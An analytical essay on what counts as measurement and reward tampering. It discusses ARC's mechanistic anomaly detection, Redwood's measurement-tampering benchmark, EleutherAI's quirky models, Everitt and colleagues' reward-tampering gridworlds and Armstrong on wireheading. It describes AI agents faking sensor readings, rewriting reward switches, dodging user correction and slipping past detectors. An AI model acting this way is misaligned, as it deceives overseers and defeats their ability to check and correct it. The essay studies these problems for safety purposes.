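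Frankel and Kartik's remedy is for the evaluator to commit in advance to relying on the data less than she would like to once she has them. Take the case where $m$ and both variances are 1 and both averages are zero, and let the evaluator estimate $\eta$ as $\beta x$. Her mean squared error is then

$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4.$$

The first term is the error from ignoring real differences, and the second is the error from the gaming that her rule provokes. If she takes the data at face value ($\beta = 1$), the error is 1, the same as if she ignored the data. If she keeps refitting the rule to the data it produces, she settles at a $\beta$ of about 0.68, with an error of about 0.32. The best choice is a $\beta$ of about 0.59, with an error of about 0.29. That choice is hard to stick to, because people game less under it and a regression on the new data would give a higher $\beta$, about 0.74.

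People can influence a signal without making it less informative. *Signaling Games* (2007) describes the classic case, in which able workers get an education to set themselves apart from less able ones, and employers, who can't observe ability directly, infer it from the education. Suppose the gain from a degree is worth two years' effort, and getting one takes an able worker one year's effort and a less able worker three. Only the able will get the degree, so it identifies them perfectly, even if it teaches them nothing. By the earlier definitions they are gaming, since their ability hasn't changed, yet the employer is better informed. The reading still depends on the facts when the people who can raise it most easily are also those with more of the target.

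Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, found something like this in Brazil. Between 2009 and 2017, federal universities switched at different times to a national exam, the ENEM, for admissions. Many pupils took the exam anyway because the government also used it to measure school quality, so the researchers could compare similar pupils for whom it mattered a great deal or hardly at all. Once the exam decided admissions, the gap in average scores between private and public schools widened by roughly 10%, which fits the suspicion that richer pupils buy more preparation. But the correlation between scores and whether students later stayed at college and graduated rose by roughly 10 to 30%. The results for earnings were inconclusive.

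This does not refute the theory of muddled information, which is about how well scores reveal what pupils would have done without the incentive. Universities care about something else, which may include the ability to prepare for an exam. Some of the preparation may also have been learning, since private-school pupils improved on a wide range of skills from the school and college curricula.

Mutual information is hard to use as a test for tampering because the damage one person does to it depends on what everybody else does. A student who memorises leaked answers makes the scores less informative if half the class has the leak, but not if the whole class has it and the examiner knows. Few people would say that she cheated only in the first case. Mutual information is a property of the whole pattern of readings, so judging one person's act requires a further argument.

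### Would the reading have been different?

The philosopher David Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, asked what distinguishes seeing from having a hallucination that happens to be correct. A scene can cause an experience that matches it without the person seeing the scene. In one of his examples, a blind man has electrodes in his brain that give him the experience of a particular landscape whenever a light meter on his head registers enough light. By chance he is facing such a landscape, and it is bright enough to set off the electrodes. He still doesn't see it, because other bright scenes would have caused the same experience.

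Lewis concludes that a person sees if the match between scene and experience is part of "a suitable pattern of counterfactual dependence". A wide range of alternative scenes would each have caused a closely matching experience, and enough of them would have caused different experiences. These conditions come in degrees, so there are borderline cases.

Lewis was writing about eyesight, and this report extends his idea to tampering. For a measurement, the test would be whether the reading would have changed to match the facts if they had been different, within a reasonable range. An influence that destroys this dependence is tampering, even if the reading is right.

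The test explains what is wrong when a bribed grader happens to give the right mark. Suppose an author pays for a mark of 80 and hands in a proof that deserves 80. The recorded mark is correct, but the grader would still have written 80 if the proof had had a fatal gap, so the university can't learn anything about the proof from the mark.

Accuracy and mutual information can miss whether a reading depends on the facts. If an author's proofs always deserve exactly 80, an honest grader and one bribed to give 80 will both be right every time. Mutual information is zero for both, because the deserved score never varies. To tell the two graders apart, we have to consider proofs the author never wrote. Lewis makes the same point about sight, using an artificial eye that works only when a loose wire touches its contact. The wearer sees whenever the wire touches, even if that rarely happens, because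 seeing depends on how the eye would have responded to other things in front of him at that moment, not on his record over time.

Statistics can also suggest that a reading depends on the facts when it doesn't. In another of Lewis's examples, a man hallucinates at random, a computer predicts each hallucination from his brain a few seconds ahead, and a screen in front of him then displays a matching scene. His experience always matches the scene, but he doesn't see the screen, because it has no effect on his experience. An agent could create the same situation with the camera by tossing a coin to decide whether to write "present" or "absent" into the file, then arranging the shelf to match. The file would be perfectly accurate and share a full bit of mutual information with the shelf, yet it would not change if someone else took the object away.

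This test gives the right answer for most cases in the two series. The photograph, the edited image and the forged mark all stop the reading from depending on the facts, as does a hidden instruction that gets full marks for any text. The room light strengthens the dependence, and so does a clear explanation, because a gap in a clearly written proof is easier to find. A confident tone weakens the dependence to the extent that it would have made the grader miss a gap, which seems right.

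Selective lighting remains a problem. Under selective lighting, the chance of a "present" report would have been 0.55 lower if the object had been missing, compared with 0.20 lower in the dark and 0.90 lower in steady light. Selective lighting therefore makes the report depend more on whether the object is there than darkness does. With the original program, the reading would have been blank instead of "in place", which differs from the actual reading but is not correct.

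That difference matters for another sort of bribe, which adds ten points to whatever mark the proof deserves. The mark still varies with every change in the proof, so the bribe passes a test of whether the reading would have differed if the facts had. It also passes a test based on mutual information, as long as the scale has room at the top for the extra points. It fails a test that also requires the reading to match the facts. Lewis declined to rule on the corresponding case for sight, in which a person's experience is systematically wrong but he knows how to work out the truth from it. For a measurement, much depends on who knows about the error. If the university knows about the ten points, it can subtract them; otherwise it will admit the wrong people.

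### A photograph that nobody uses

Now suppose the agent brings a photograph but never uses it. Every morning it checks the shelf and then stands beside the camera, ready to hold up the photograph if the object is missing. The object is there all month, so the camera takes thirty accurate pictures of it.

Lewis considered a close analogue. A man's eyes work normally and show him what is in front of him, but a *censor* stands by to ensure that he has exactly that experience whatever the scene. The scene happens to produce the required experience, so the censor does nothing. Lewis called this a hard case and decided that the man does not see, because he cannot tell one scene from another by looking. One might object that if the scene had changed and the censor had stayed idle, the experience would have changed too. Lewis replied that the censor is idle only because the scene is as it is, so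 we may not hold its idleness fixed when we imagine a different scene.

Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, argued that the man plainly does see, and reported that most of the people he consulted agreed. (Bruce Le Catt was a pen name of Lewis, who was arguing against himself.) Le Catt proposed examining the process one step at a time. In the camera case, if the object had been missing, the light travelling from the shelf would have been different. If that light had been different after the agent had already checked the shelf and relaxed, the image would have been different. Each step depends on the one before, even though the image doesn't depend on the object, because a missing object would also have alerted the agent. Le Catt called this *stepwise* dependence and held that it is enough for seeing. He added that the censor has to be separate from the mechanism that produces the experience.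 If it were built into that mechanism, it would be unclear, both intuitively and on his revised test, whether the man sees.

The case for Lewis's original verdict is stronger for measurement than for sight. The camera's owner wants to know whether "in place" is evidence that the object is there, and it isn't, because she would have received the same report even if the object were gone. If she uses the camera as a burglar alarm, she has had no working alarm all month, although every image is genuine.

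But it is odd to call thirty untouched images tampered with. If the agent gives up its plan on the tenth day, the first nine or so images would count as tampered with and the rest would not, though the camera did the same thing throughout. Le Catt's view better fits the intuition that untouched images have not been tampered with. It may be best to say that the agent disabled the measurement without falsifying any of its readings. The counterfactual test detects the disabling, but not whether any particular image was produced improperly.

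### More accurate by unacceptable means

The influences discussed so far make a reading misleading or uninformative, but influence can also make a reading more informative. Suppose a thief has hidden a painting in one of two equally likely places, and a witness knows which but is reluctant to help. Without pressure, he names the right place 60% of the time. An investigator threatens to hurt him, and because the police can check his answer within the hour, he then names the right place 95% of the time.

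The threat produces the same figures as switching on the room light, with accuracy rising from 0.60 to 0.95 and mutual information from 0.03 to 0.71 bits. It also passes the counterfactual test, since the witness would very probably have named the other place if the painting had been there. Neither version of the criterion can therefore distinguish the threat from the light.

Threats can make testimony unreliable, because frightened people say what they think the questioner wants to hear. When threats have this effect, both versions condemn them. But threatening this witness would still be wrong, even though the police can check the answers. Everitt and colleagues raise a similar problem with forceful interrogation.

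A better reply is that the investigator wrongs the witness but doesn't damage the measurement, so this is coercion but not tampering. That is a reasonable way to use the word if tampering means damaging the evidence. It fits less well when the person applying the pressure is the one whose work is being examined. Suppose a candidate knows that her proof is sound and threatens the grader to make him check every line. The mark is correct, and it would have been lower if the proof had contained a mistake. An examination board could accept all of that and still annul the mark, because nobody gave candidates permission to influence the grader with threats.

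## Did the reading come about in the normal way?

A grader who checks every line because a candidate has threatened him may arrive at the right mark, but graders don't normally work that way. So perhaps we should study how readings come about when nobody interferes, and suspect any reading that came about differently. ARC has proposed a test of this kind for AI systems that might corrupt the sensors people use to check on them. With such a test, nobody would have to list the permitted ways of influencing a sensor or foresee every trick.

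### Why several readings agree

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* begins with a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a machine-learning model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) The model may predict pictures of the diamond because the diamond will stay in place, or because someone will interfere with the cameras. The pictures could be the same either way, so ARC wants to tell the cases apart by examining how the model arrives at its prediction.

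In pictures of a diamond that stays put, millions of pixels have to fit together, cameras at different angles have to show the same thing, and the diamond has to keep its shape and position from frame to frame. In training data without tampering, the readings fit this very specific pattern because there is a diamond and every camera registers light from it. If a thief takes the diamond and feeds the cameras convincing fake images, the readings fit the pattern only because the thief designed them to. A model that predicts both cases correctly has presumably computed the readings from a stable diamond in the first case and from the thief's efforts in the second. Someone who understood how the model makes its usual predictions could then check whether a new prediction came about in the same way.

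ARC also gives a simpler example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. A *glider* is a small pattern that travels diagonally, one cell every four steps. Two sensors sit 50 cells apart along a diagonal, so a glider that sets off the first will set off the second 200 steps later. Suppose this delay always comes from a single glider in the training data. Someone could produce the same signals by launching two gliders with the right timing.

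*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is ARC's name for the general task. Let $f(x)$ be some property of a model's output for the input $x$, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will look safe, and let $D$ be a set of reference cases. For a new input $x^*$, the task is to work out how much of

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_D[f]$$

comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary within $D$, and how much comes from something new.

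For example, suppose a model of the camera and shelf gives a score of 95 when the object is there and 5 when it is missing, and each happens in half of the reference cases. The average is 50. If a new case scores 95 because the object is there, the object accounts for the whole difference of +45. If someone holds up a photograph in front of an empty shelf, the score is again 95. But the empty shelf accounts for −45, so the other +90 must have come from something new. (Real mechanisms rarely add up this neatly, and ARC was still looking for a method that works when they don't.)

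Ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual inputs, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection flags unusual processing. The mechanistic method can therefore pass a strange input that is processed in the usual way and flag an ordinary-looking input that isn't.

### Two mechanisms that pass the same test

The proposal works only if different mechanisms leave a detectable difference. Paul Christiano, who developed it, looked for cases where they might not, and ARC's best example comes from number theory.

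The *Fermat test* checks whether a number $n$ is prime. Pick a random whole number $a$ smaller than $n$, and check whether $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$:

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n.$$

A prime passes for every $a$, and most other numbers soon fail. For instance, 15 fails for $a = 2$ because dividing $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ by 15 leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2. But a few composite numbers, the *Carmichael numbers*, pass for every $a$. The smallest is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$.

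To see why 561 passes, we need one fact about primes: if $p$ is prime and does not divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $p$. For 3, 11 and 17, the exponent $p - 1$ is 2, 10 and 16, and all three of these divide 560:

$$560 = 280 \times 2 = 56 \times 10 = 35 \times 16.$$

So $a^{560}$ is a power of $a^2$, of $a^{10}$ and of $a^{16}$, and it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by each of the three primes. Multiplying by $a$, we find that $a^{561}$ and $a$ leave the same remainder. (If one of the primes divides $a$, both remainders are zero.) Since 3, 11 and 17 all divide $a^{561} - a$, their product 561 does too, and 561 passes the test.

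A number $n$ passes for every $a$ if no prime divides it twice and $p - 1$ divides $n - 1$ for every prime $p$ that divides $n$. (ARC leaves out the first condition, without which 9 would qualify.) A prime meets the second condition trivially, because its only prime divisor is $n$ itself. For 561, which is $3 \times 11 \times 17$, 560 has to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16. Primes and composites like 561 therefore pass for different reasons, and the test result doesn't show which reason applies.

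In ARC's analogy, passing the test corresponds to a sensor showing happy people, primes to people who are really happy, and Carmichael numbers to tampering. Random numbers that pass are nearly always prime, so the test seems a good definition of "prime". But it becomes unreliable when someone uses it to search for a number with another property that is rare among primes. As an extreme case, suppose we want a multiple of 3, greater than 3, that passes for every $a$. No prime qualifies, so the search continues until it reaches 561, a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for plans with good-looking results can end with one that tampers with the sensor.

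Better tests can tell the two kinds of number apart. The Rabin–Miller test uses the fact that if $n$ is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 are 1 and $n - 1$. For 561 and $a = 2$, $2^{560}$ leaves a remainder of 1, so we can halve the exponent until the remainder changes. The remainder is still 1 for $2^{280}$, but it is 67 for $2^{140}$. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, and $67^2 = 4489 = 8 \times 561 + 1$ leaves a remainder of 1, 561 cannot be prime.

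So primality is not a true counterexample. Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms gave the same result and nobody had an efficient way to tell them apart. He worried about how anyone would find the better test. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they first had a quick test that caught Carmichael numbers, and there is no obvious way to derive the later test from the earlier one automatically. Training might likewise produce a model whose predictions cover both real diamonds and fakes, but with nothing inside it that marks the difference. Looking inside such a model would not help, however well we understood it.

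### From a 20% guess to the back burner

In late 2022, Christiano guessed there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He found the claim striking because it would have consequences for number theory and physics as well as neural networks. The lack of counterexamples was weak evidence for it, because nobody had said precisely what makes two mechanisms distinct. A detector could still work well in practice even if no such theorem holds, since the theorem would have to cover every case.

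ARC has since given the idea less attention. In a later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. He writes that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it, and that the idea is "mostly on the back burner". He speaks only for himself and says many of his colleagues are still optimistic.

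ARC now works mainly on how to explain what a neural network does. One of its best results is a way to estimate the average output of a simple kind of network from its weights, more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. The guarantee holds on average over networks with random weights, but developers need explanations of trained networks. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives less than even odds of finding good explanations of trained networks, and he says in the comments that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest ones. He gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. (This doesn't revise the 20%, which was about whether a theorem is true.) He still expects explanations to help developers reward a model according to what causes their observations, but ARC has spent little time on this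 lately.

### The measurement tampering benchmark

In 2023, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the first experiments based on these ideas. In them, Roger and colleagues counted a faked success as measurement tampering only if the AI system subverted the measurements on purpose and the measurements were robust enough that they would not all fail together by chance.

The benchmark consists of four datasets. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer.

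| Dataset | Text | Measurements | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program in which a protector and a robber act on a list | Greatest shine, greatest hardness, printed description | Is the diamond still in the list? |
| Generated stories | A story about an AI that has to earn a set profit | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | Is the money really in the account? |
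| Text properties | A passage with rules for revising it, each with a condition | Whether the revised passage contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Does the passage meet the last condition, which calls for all three? |
| Function correctness | A programming problem, a proposed solution and some test cases | Whether each test passes | Is the solution correct? |

In the *trusted* part of each dataset, the examples are simple and the measurements always match the truth. In the *untrusted* part, the measurements sometimes all come out positive when the true answer is no. A detector has to separate these fake positives from the real ones without seeing the true answers for the untrusted part. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

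Most of the detectors start from a language model that has learned to predict the measurements, and add a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input. The most successful method overall relies on tampering that only partly succeeds. If someone hacks one camera but not the other, the two cameras' measurements will conflict. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones with conflicting measurements, and hoped that it would also detect tampering that had fully succeeded. A second method, closer to ARC's idea of abnormality, trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that the fake positives will look more unusual than the real ones.

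On the diamond data, these two probes scored 0.93 and 0.91. Without using the true answers, the researchers chose cut-offs meant to let through 5% of the fakes, and the probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. It is harder to say how much better a detector could have done, because Roger and colleagues write in one place that their methods come close to a probe trained on the true answers, and in another that they do not.

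Another method, *exclusion fine-tuning*, tested the mechanism idea more directly. The model learns to predict every individual measurement, but it gets no training on the combined verdict for untrusted examples where all the measurements are positive. If the model predicts the measurements by working out whether the diamond is there, the combined verdict should come to depend on the diamond and not on signs of tampering. The method scored 0.89, but a simpler version that skipped those untrusted examples altogether scored 0.90. Roger and colleagues conclude that the method probably doesn't work for the reason they proposed.

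On the generated stories, the best probe beat the simple methods but fell well short of one trained on the true answers. A probe trained only to recognise positives in the trusted stories did worse than chance, ranking fakes above real successes more often than not. So a detector can learn what success normally looks like from clean, simple cases and still be misled by harder ones.

None of the new methods beat the simplest ones on function correctness. In one example, a function meant to add two numbers instead returns twice the first number. It passes both tests, which add 1 to 1 and 2 to 2. Roger and colleagues attribute the methods' failure mainly to the underlying model, which predicted test results poorly and could not judge correctness well even when trained on the true answers. The structure they hoped to exploit may also be missing. A program that passes some tests and fails others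 usually just has a bug, so conflicting results are not evidence of tampering. And a model can predict a test result by checking the lines of code that the test uses, without working out whether the whole function is correct.

The faulty adding function is also a doubtful case of tampering. Someone could have written it without meaning to fool the tests, and tests that miss such a simple mistake aren't robust. Roger and colleagues admit that their datasets contain only toy versions of tampering, since no AI system had an incentive to produce the examples or to avoid detection.

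Their glossary shows another problem with the definition. It divides reward hacking into *specification gaming* (in Everitt and colleagues' sense of "gaming"), which exploits the reward as the developers wrote it down, and *reward tampering*, which makes the actual reward higher than the written rule would give. Suppose an AI system steals the diamond and fakes the camera images. This is specification gaming if the written rule rewards the appearance of a diamond, but reward tampering if the rule rewards having a diamond in the vault. According to the glossary, measurement tampering can be either, so the category depends on how the rule was worded. Measurement tampering then differs from other reward hacking only in that the AI system deliberately makes several robust measurements fail together.

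### Alice and Bob

Later researchers have tested detectors on models with two known ways of answering. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes "quirky" language models that the group trained in 2023. The models learned to answer as accurately as they could when a question began with the name Alice, and to apply a fixed but unreliable rule of thumb when it began with Bob. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so the answer alone may not show which method the model used.

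*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tried many kinds of detector on such models. The detectors learned what was normal from one set of examples, then had to flag those in a second set that differed substantially. Some detectors separated the two kinds of behaviour very well on some tasks, but none was reliable on every task. This is a fairly easy version of the problem, because the researchers built both mechanisms into the models and knew which names triggered them. They would not have that knowledge about a model that discovered how to fake a sensor reading during training.

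### The camera and the grader

Suppose the reference cases for the camera are a year of images taken under the ceiling light. The photograph and the edited file both fail the test, because neither image comes from light the object reflected. They fail even on days when the object is on the shelf, so this test has an advantage over checking whether the reading was correct.

The criterion also helps with the agent who stands by all month with a photograph and never uses it. All thirty images came from the object through the light and the lens, so all thirty are normal, and we no longer seem to have to call untouched images tampered with. But the owner still had no working alarm, and she can't learn that from a test of how the actual images came about.

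Selective lighting passes this test for the same reason, at least if we examine one image at a time. Whenever the lamp is on, the camera photographs the shelf in the usual way. But whether the lamp is on depends on what is on the shelf, which is abnormal, and we will notice this only if we ask why the lamp was on as well as why the image shows the object.

Suppose the ceiling light fails and the agent brings a torch. This is as legitimate as switching on the room light, but no reference image was taken by torchlight. The new image is abnormal if the normal mechanism is "light from the ceiling lamp bounces off the object into the lens", but normal if it is "light bounces off the object into the lens". Under a still looser description, "light bounces off something in front of the camera into the lens", the photograph would count as normal too. All three descriptions fit every image in the reference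 set.

A picture can count as abnormal even when the real object is in place. ARC considers a robber who, between two camera frames, replaces a diamond with a replica that matches it atom for atom. The picture still counts as abnormal, because a diamond normally looks the same from frame to frame by withstanding small disturbances, and here someone replaced it. But suppose a guard catches the robber and puts the real diamond back before the next frame. This is also a large disturbance followed by a careful repair, so by the same reasoning the picture is abnormal, although the guard did exactly what the owner wanted.

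The owner wants the camera to show the diamond in the normal way, but doesn't mind if the diamond got there in an unusual way. Testing for this requires splitting the explanation of the picture at the diamond and looking for anomalies only in the part that leads from the diamond to the picture. The whole process was normal in every reference case, so those cases don't show where to make the split, and someone has to specify that the diamond is the target.

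Marks for proofs also raise the opposite problem, because the criterion can penalise clear writing for being new and excuse misleading practices that are already common. A hidden instruction is abnormal if no earlier author used one, and a threat is abnormal if no earlier grader was afraid. But a helpful diagram is just as abnormal if earlier authors wrote only in words. If graders have always gone easier on confident authors, a confident tone is part of how marks normally come about. Hidden instructions would also count as normal if enough authors in the reference set had used them.

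### Who chooses the reference cases

ARC assumes that in its reference cases, whenever the diamond appears to be in the vault, it really is. This rules out old abuses, but in practice someone has to make sure the assumption holds. Roger and colleagues did this by keeping the trusted examples simple. For the function data, they trusted only functions of up to four lines, and removed any that were wrong but passed at least some of the tests. They could identify these because they already knew which functions were correct.

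This need not be circular. People can often recognise tampering in simple cases and need help only with complicated ones, much as a bank clerk who has handled many genuine notes can spot a new kind of forgery. It is also easier to identify a hundred honest readings than to write down everything that made them honest. Such examples are more useful than a list of forbidden acts to a designer who can't foresee how an AI system will attack a sensor.

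But "normal" still depends on the designer, who decides which cases go into the reference set, how specifically to describe what they have in common, and which part of the process has to stay the same. For example, we can't determine from a year of images taken under the ceiling light whether torchlight is acceptable. We would have to ask the owner, who knows what she meant the camera to do.

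## Tampering defined by what the measurer intended

The last of the four criteria defines tampering as influencing the measurement through any causal path that the owner did not intend the agent to use. Everitt and colleagues worked out a precise version for agents that learn from reward.

In their account, a *reward function*, usually a computer program, turns information about the world into a number. The information comes from something like a camera. An agent can interfere with the function or with its input, so they define tampering separately for each.

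The designers of a reward function (RF) hope it will reward the intended task, either from the start or after a user has corrected it. They rely on assumptions they may never have written down, which Everitt and colleagues call the *intended-RF conditions*. An agent tampers with the reward function if it "influences it by causing some intended-RF conditions to fail".

Designers also assume some relationship between the features of the world that matter for the task and the observations that reach the reward function. They usually expect this relationship to vary a little. An agent tampers with the function's input if it "changes the relationship beyond its intended range of variation".

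In the camera case, an agent tampers with the function if it rewrites the program to always output "in place", and with the input if it holds up a photograph or edits the stored image.

### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to find where an agent could benefit from tampering. These are causal graphs that also show the agent's choices and what it is trying to maximise. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow represents causal influence, as in the graphs for the camera and the grader. A dotted arrow leads into a decision and shows what the agent knows when it decides.

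An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring about an event if it can do so and the event would raise its reward. It can have such a goal only for variables that lie on a causal path from one of its decisions to a reward. A designer can therefore trace every path from decisions to rewards and ask which ones the agent should use.

### Rocks, diamonds and two switches

The running example is a *gridworld*, a simulated board where an agent moves from square to square and can push rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The user wants diamonds and no rocks in a goal area, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks.

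In the version about tampering with the reward function, the actual reward depends on two switches:

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} D_t + \theta_{\text{rock}} K_t,$$

where $D_t$ and $K_t$ are the numbers of diamonds and rocks in the goal area. Each switch is a square on the board, and its value flips between +1 and −1 when the agent steps on it. The switches start out wrong, so the agent earns reward for rocks instead of diamonds. There is also a user on the board, and a visit to the user sets both switches to their intended values. With one diamond and two rocks on the board, the possible rewards per step include these:

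| In the goal area | Switches as intended (diamond +1, rock −1) | Switches at the start (diamond −1, rock +1) | Both switches at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Two rocks | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| The diamond and two rocks | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The intended-RF conditions require that the agent not walk around the user to avoid a correction and not step on the switches. An agent that meets them can visit the user, fetch the diamond and earn a reward of 1 per step. An agent that simply maximises reward sets both switches to +1 and brings everything it can find, which earns 3.

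Let $A_t$ be the agent's action at step $t$, $S_t$ the positions of the pieces and $\Theta_t$ the values of the switches. The designers want the agent to earn reward along the paths

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \quad\text{and}\quad A_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to R_3,$$

where it moves the pieces and the reward follows from where they are. They don't want it to use paths through the switches, such as $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. The user cares about where the diamonds end up, and rarely about the switches for their own sake.

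*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, reports experiments on an earlier board where words set what earns reward and the agent can push them around. The board has more rocks than diamonds, and an ordinary learning agent quickly learned that it could earn more by changing the rule. It earned more reward than an agent designed to ignore such opportunities, but did much worse when judged by diamonds.

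The intended-RF conditions distinguish legitimate influence from tampering more finely than the paths do. When the agent visits the user, its influence also runs through the switches, as the designers want. When the agent walks around the user, the switches stay as they are, but this is still tampering because the designers were counting on the user to correct them. An agent can therefore tamper with a reward function by preventing changes to it.

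Suppose instead that the agent steps on the switches until both have their intended values. The reward function is now correct, but the agent has still tampered with it, because the designers wanted the user to decide what the agent gets rewarded for and the agent has taken over that decision. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that modify the software they run in, describes tampering as exploiting the feedback channel for illusory gains that don't advance the real objective. That definition would not cover this agent, because it gains nothing illusory by correcting its own switches.

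### The same board without labels

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the probability of each possible next state of the world depends only on the current state and that action. Each state has a reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody can identify tampering with the reward function from such a model alone.

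We can count the switches as part of the state by writing $\bar S_t = (S_t, \Theta_t)$. The reward is then a function of $\bar S_t$ that multiplies the piece counts by the switch values and adds the results, and nothing on the board can alter that function. The wanted and unwanted paths merge into a single path, $A_1 \to \bar S_2 \to R_2$. Stepping on a switch and pushing a diamond are both ways to reach a state with a higher reward. To call one of them tampering, someone has to add that the switches represent the reward function and that the agent should leave them alone.

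The board with movable words shows that designers choose which moves count as tampering. Its designers borrowed the idea from *Baba Is You*, a game in which players solve puzzles by pushing words to change the rules. When an agent makes the same kind of move on the designers' board, it is tampering.

### Tampering with the input

In the other version of the board, the agent sees only the four squares to its upper right. The reward function uses the same view and counts the diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. On this board, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own field of vision. It earns the most by covering all four visible squares with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

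The designers want the agent's influence to run from its action to the pieces, then to the observation and the reward. If $\Theta^O$ describes how the features that matter show up in the observation, the unwanted path is

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2.$$

Here the fakes also hinder the agent, because they cover up what it needs to see. Everitt and colleagues expect a stronger incentive to tamper when the agent and the reward function receive separate observations.

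The example of an agent that turns its head shows why the definition refers to an intended range. If the agent looks away from the goal area, someone could remove the diamond and the observation would stay the same. The observation no longer depends on the facts, just as if the agent had taped a picture to the lens. But designers who give an agent a movable head expect it to look around, so looking away is permissible variation.

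The definition also requires someone to specify which features matter, because a photograph in front of the lens changes how the image relates to the object on the shelf but not how it relates to the room as a whole. If the owner had set up the camera to test its focus, it would be fine to put the photograph in front of it.

Selective lighting was a problem for the earlier criteria. Here, whether it counts as tampering depends on how we describe the relationship. If the owner describes it by the state of the lamp and accepts both "on" and "off", an agent that lights the room only when the object is there stays within that range. But Everitt and colleagues loosely define the relationship by how the input would respond if someone had changed the feature a moment earlier. With selective lighting, if someone had removed the object before the agent looked, the room would have stayed dark. In a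 room that is always lit, the camera would have shown an empty shelf, and in a room that is always dark, it would have shown nothing whether or not the object was there. The owner can accept both of those relationships and still object to a lamp that comes on only when the object is there.

### What falls outside the definitions

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from "gaming" a reward function, by which they mean exploiting a function that the designers got wrong. If the board had no user or switches, and the reward function mistakenly rewarded gathering rocks, an agent that gathered them would get reward it shouldn't get. But it wouldn't have influenced the function or changed the information the function receives about the board. Protecting the function from the agent wouldn't help, because the designers would have to rewrite it.

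Gaming and tampering aren't always easy to separate. Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming, in which the agent corrupts the input to the reward function. They also mention a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. An agent that used this bug to change its score would be both exploiting a flaw in the game and tampering with its reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a related distinction within reward hacking, between flawed rewards and environments with loopholes, but calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the rewards and the environment's constraints together specify the task.

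The definition also omits coercion, which is a harder case. One way to stop an agent from falsifying feedback is to have it treat the feedback as evidence about what the user wants, so it gains nothing by distorting it. Such an agent may still have an incentive to seek more evidence, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user. If the user answers truthfully, the interrogation brings the agent's idea of the task closer to the intended one, so it need not break any condition the designers were relying on to get the reward right.

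The witness who gives better answers under threat poses the same problem. The general criterion of intended paths works better here than the two definitions do, because it doesn't depend on whether the influence made the reading worse. Examiners intend candidates to affect their marks through the grader's understanding of the proof, not through his fear.

### The tester and the inspector

Everitt and colleagues chose to put intention into their definitions. Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, argues that it can't be left out. *Wireheading* originally meant stimulating the brain's pleasure centre directly, as in experiments where rats pressed a button for the stimulation and forgot to eat. In AI, it means that a system takes control of its reward signal instead of doing its task. Armstrong's argument goes as follows:

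1. An AI system's reward depends entirely on whether a certain person presses a button.
2. The system tricks the person into pressing it.
3. If the person is a tester whom the developers asked to press the button when the system behaves well, this is a clear case of wireheading.
4. If the person is a meddlesome government inspector whom the developers want out of the way, it isn't wireheading, because they want the button pressed and don't care how.
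5. The software and its behaviour are the same in both cases.
6. So the software and its behaviour don't determine whether the system is wireheading. The difference lies in the goal. With the tester, the button stood in for good behaviour, and with the inspector, getting it pressed was the whole point.

The system did deceive the inspector and ruin his inspection, and one might reject the fourth premise for that reason. But this strengthens the conclusion, because the system has tampered with a measurement relative to the inspector's purpose and done its job relative to the developers' purpose. Whose purpose should count is a further dispute. The argument also doesn't excuse the deception, which may be wrong in both cases.

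The conclusion is narrower than the post's title suggests. Armstrong shows that we can't recognise wireheading from the system alone, but we can still look at how people use the button. The developers would rely on the tester's verdict when deciding whether to release the system, and would ignore the inspector's. An outsider could discover this without asking anyone about their intentions.

### Barometers and domes

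In a later post, *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong proposes a definition that still refers to a goal but doesn't need a list of forbidden paths. An agent wireheads if it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" instead of moving towards some implicit goal. People intended the channel to measure that goal, but the manipulation stops it from doing so. "Narrow" means that the channel is in some sense much smaller than what it measures.

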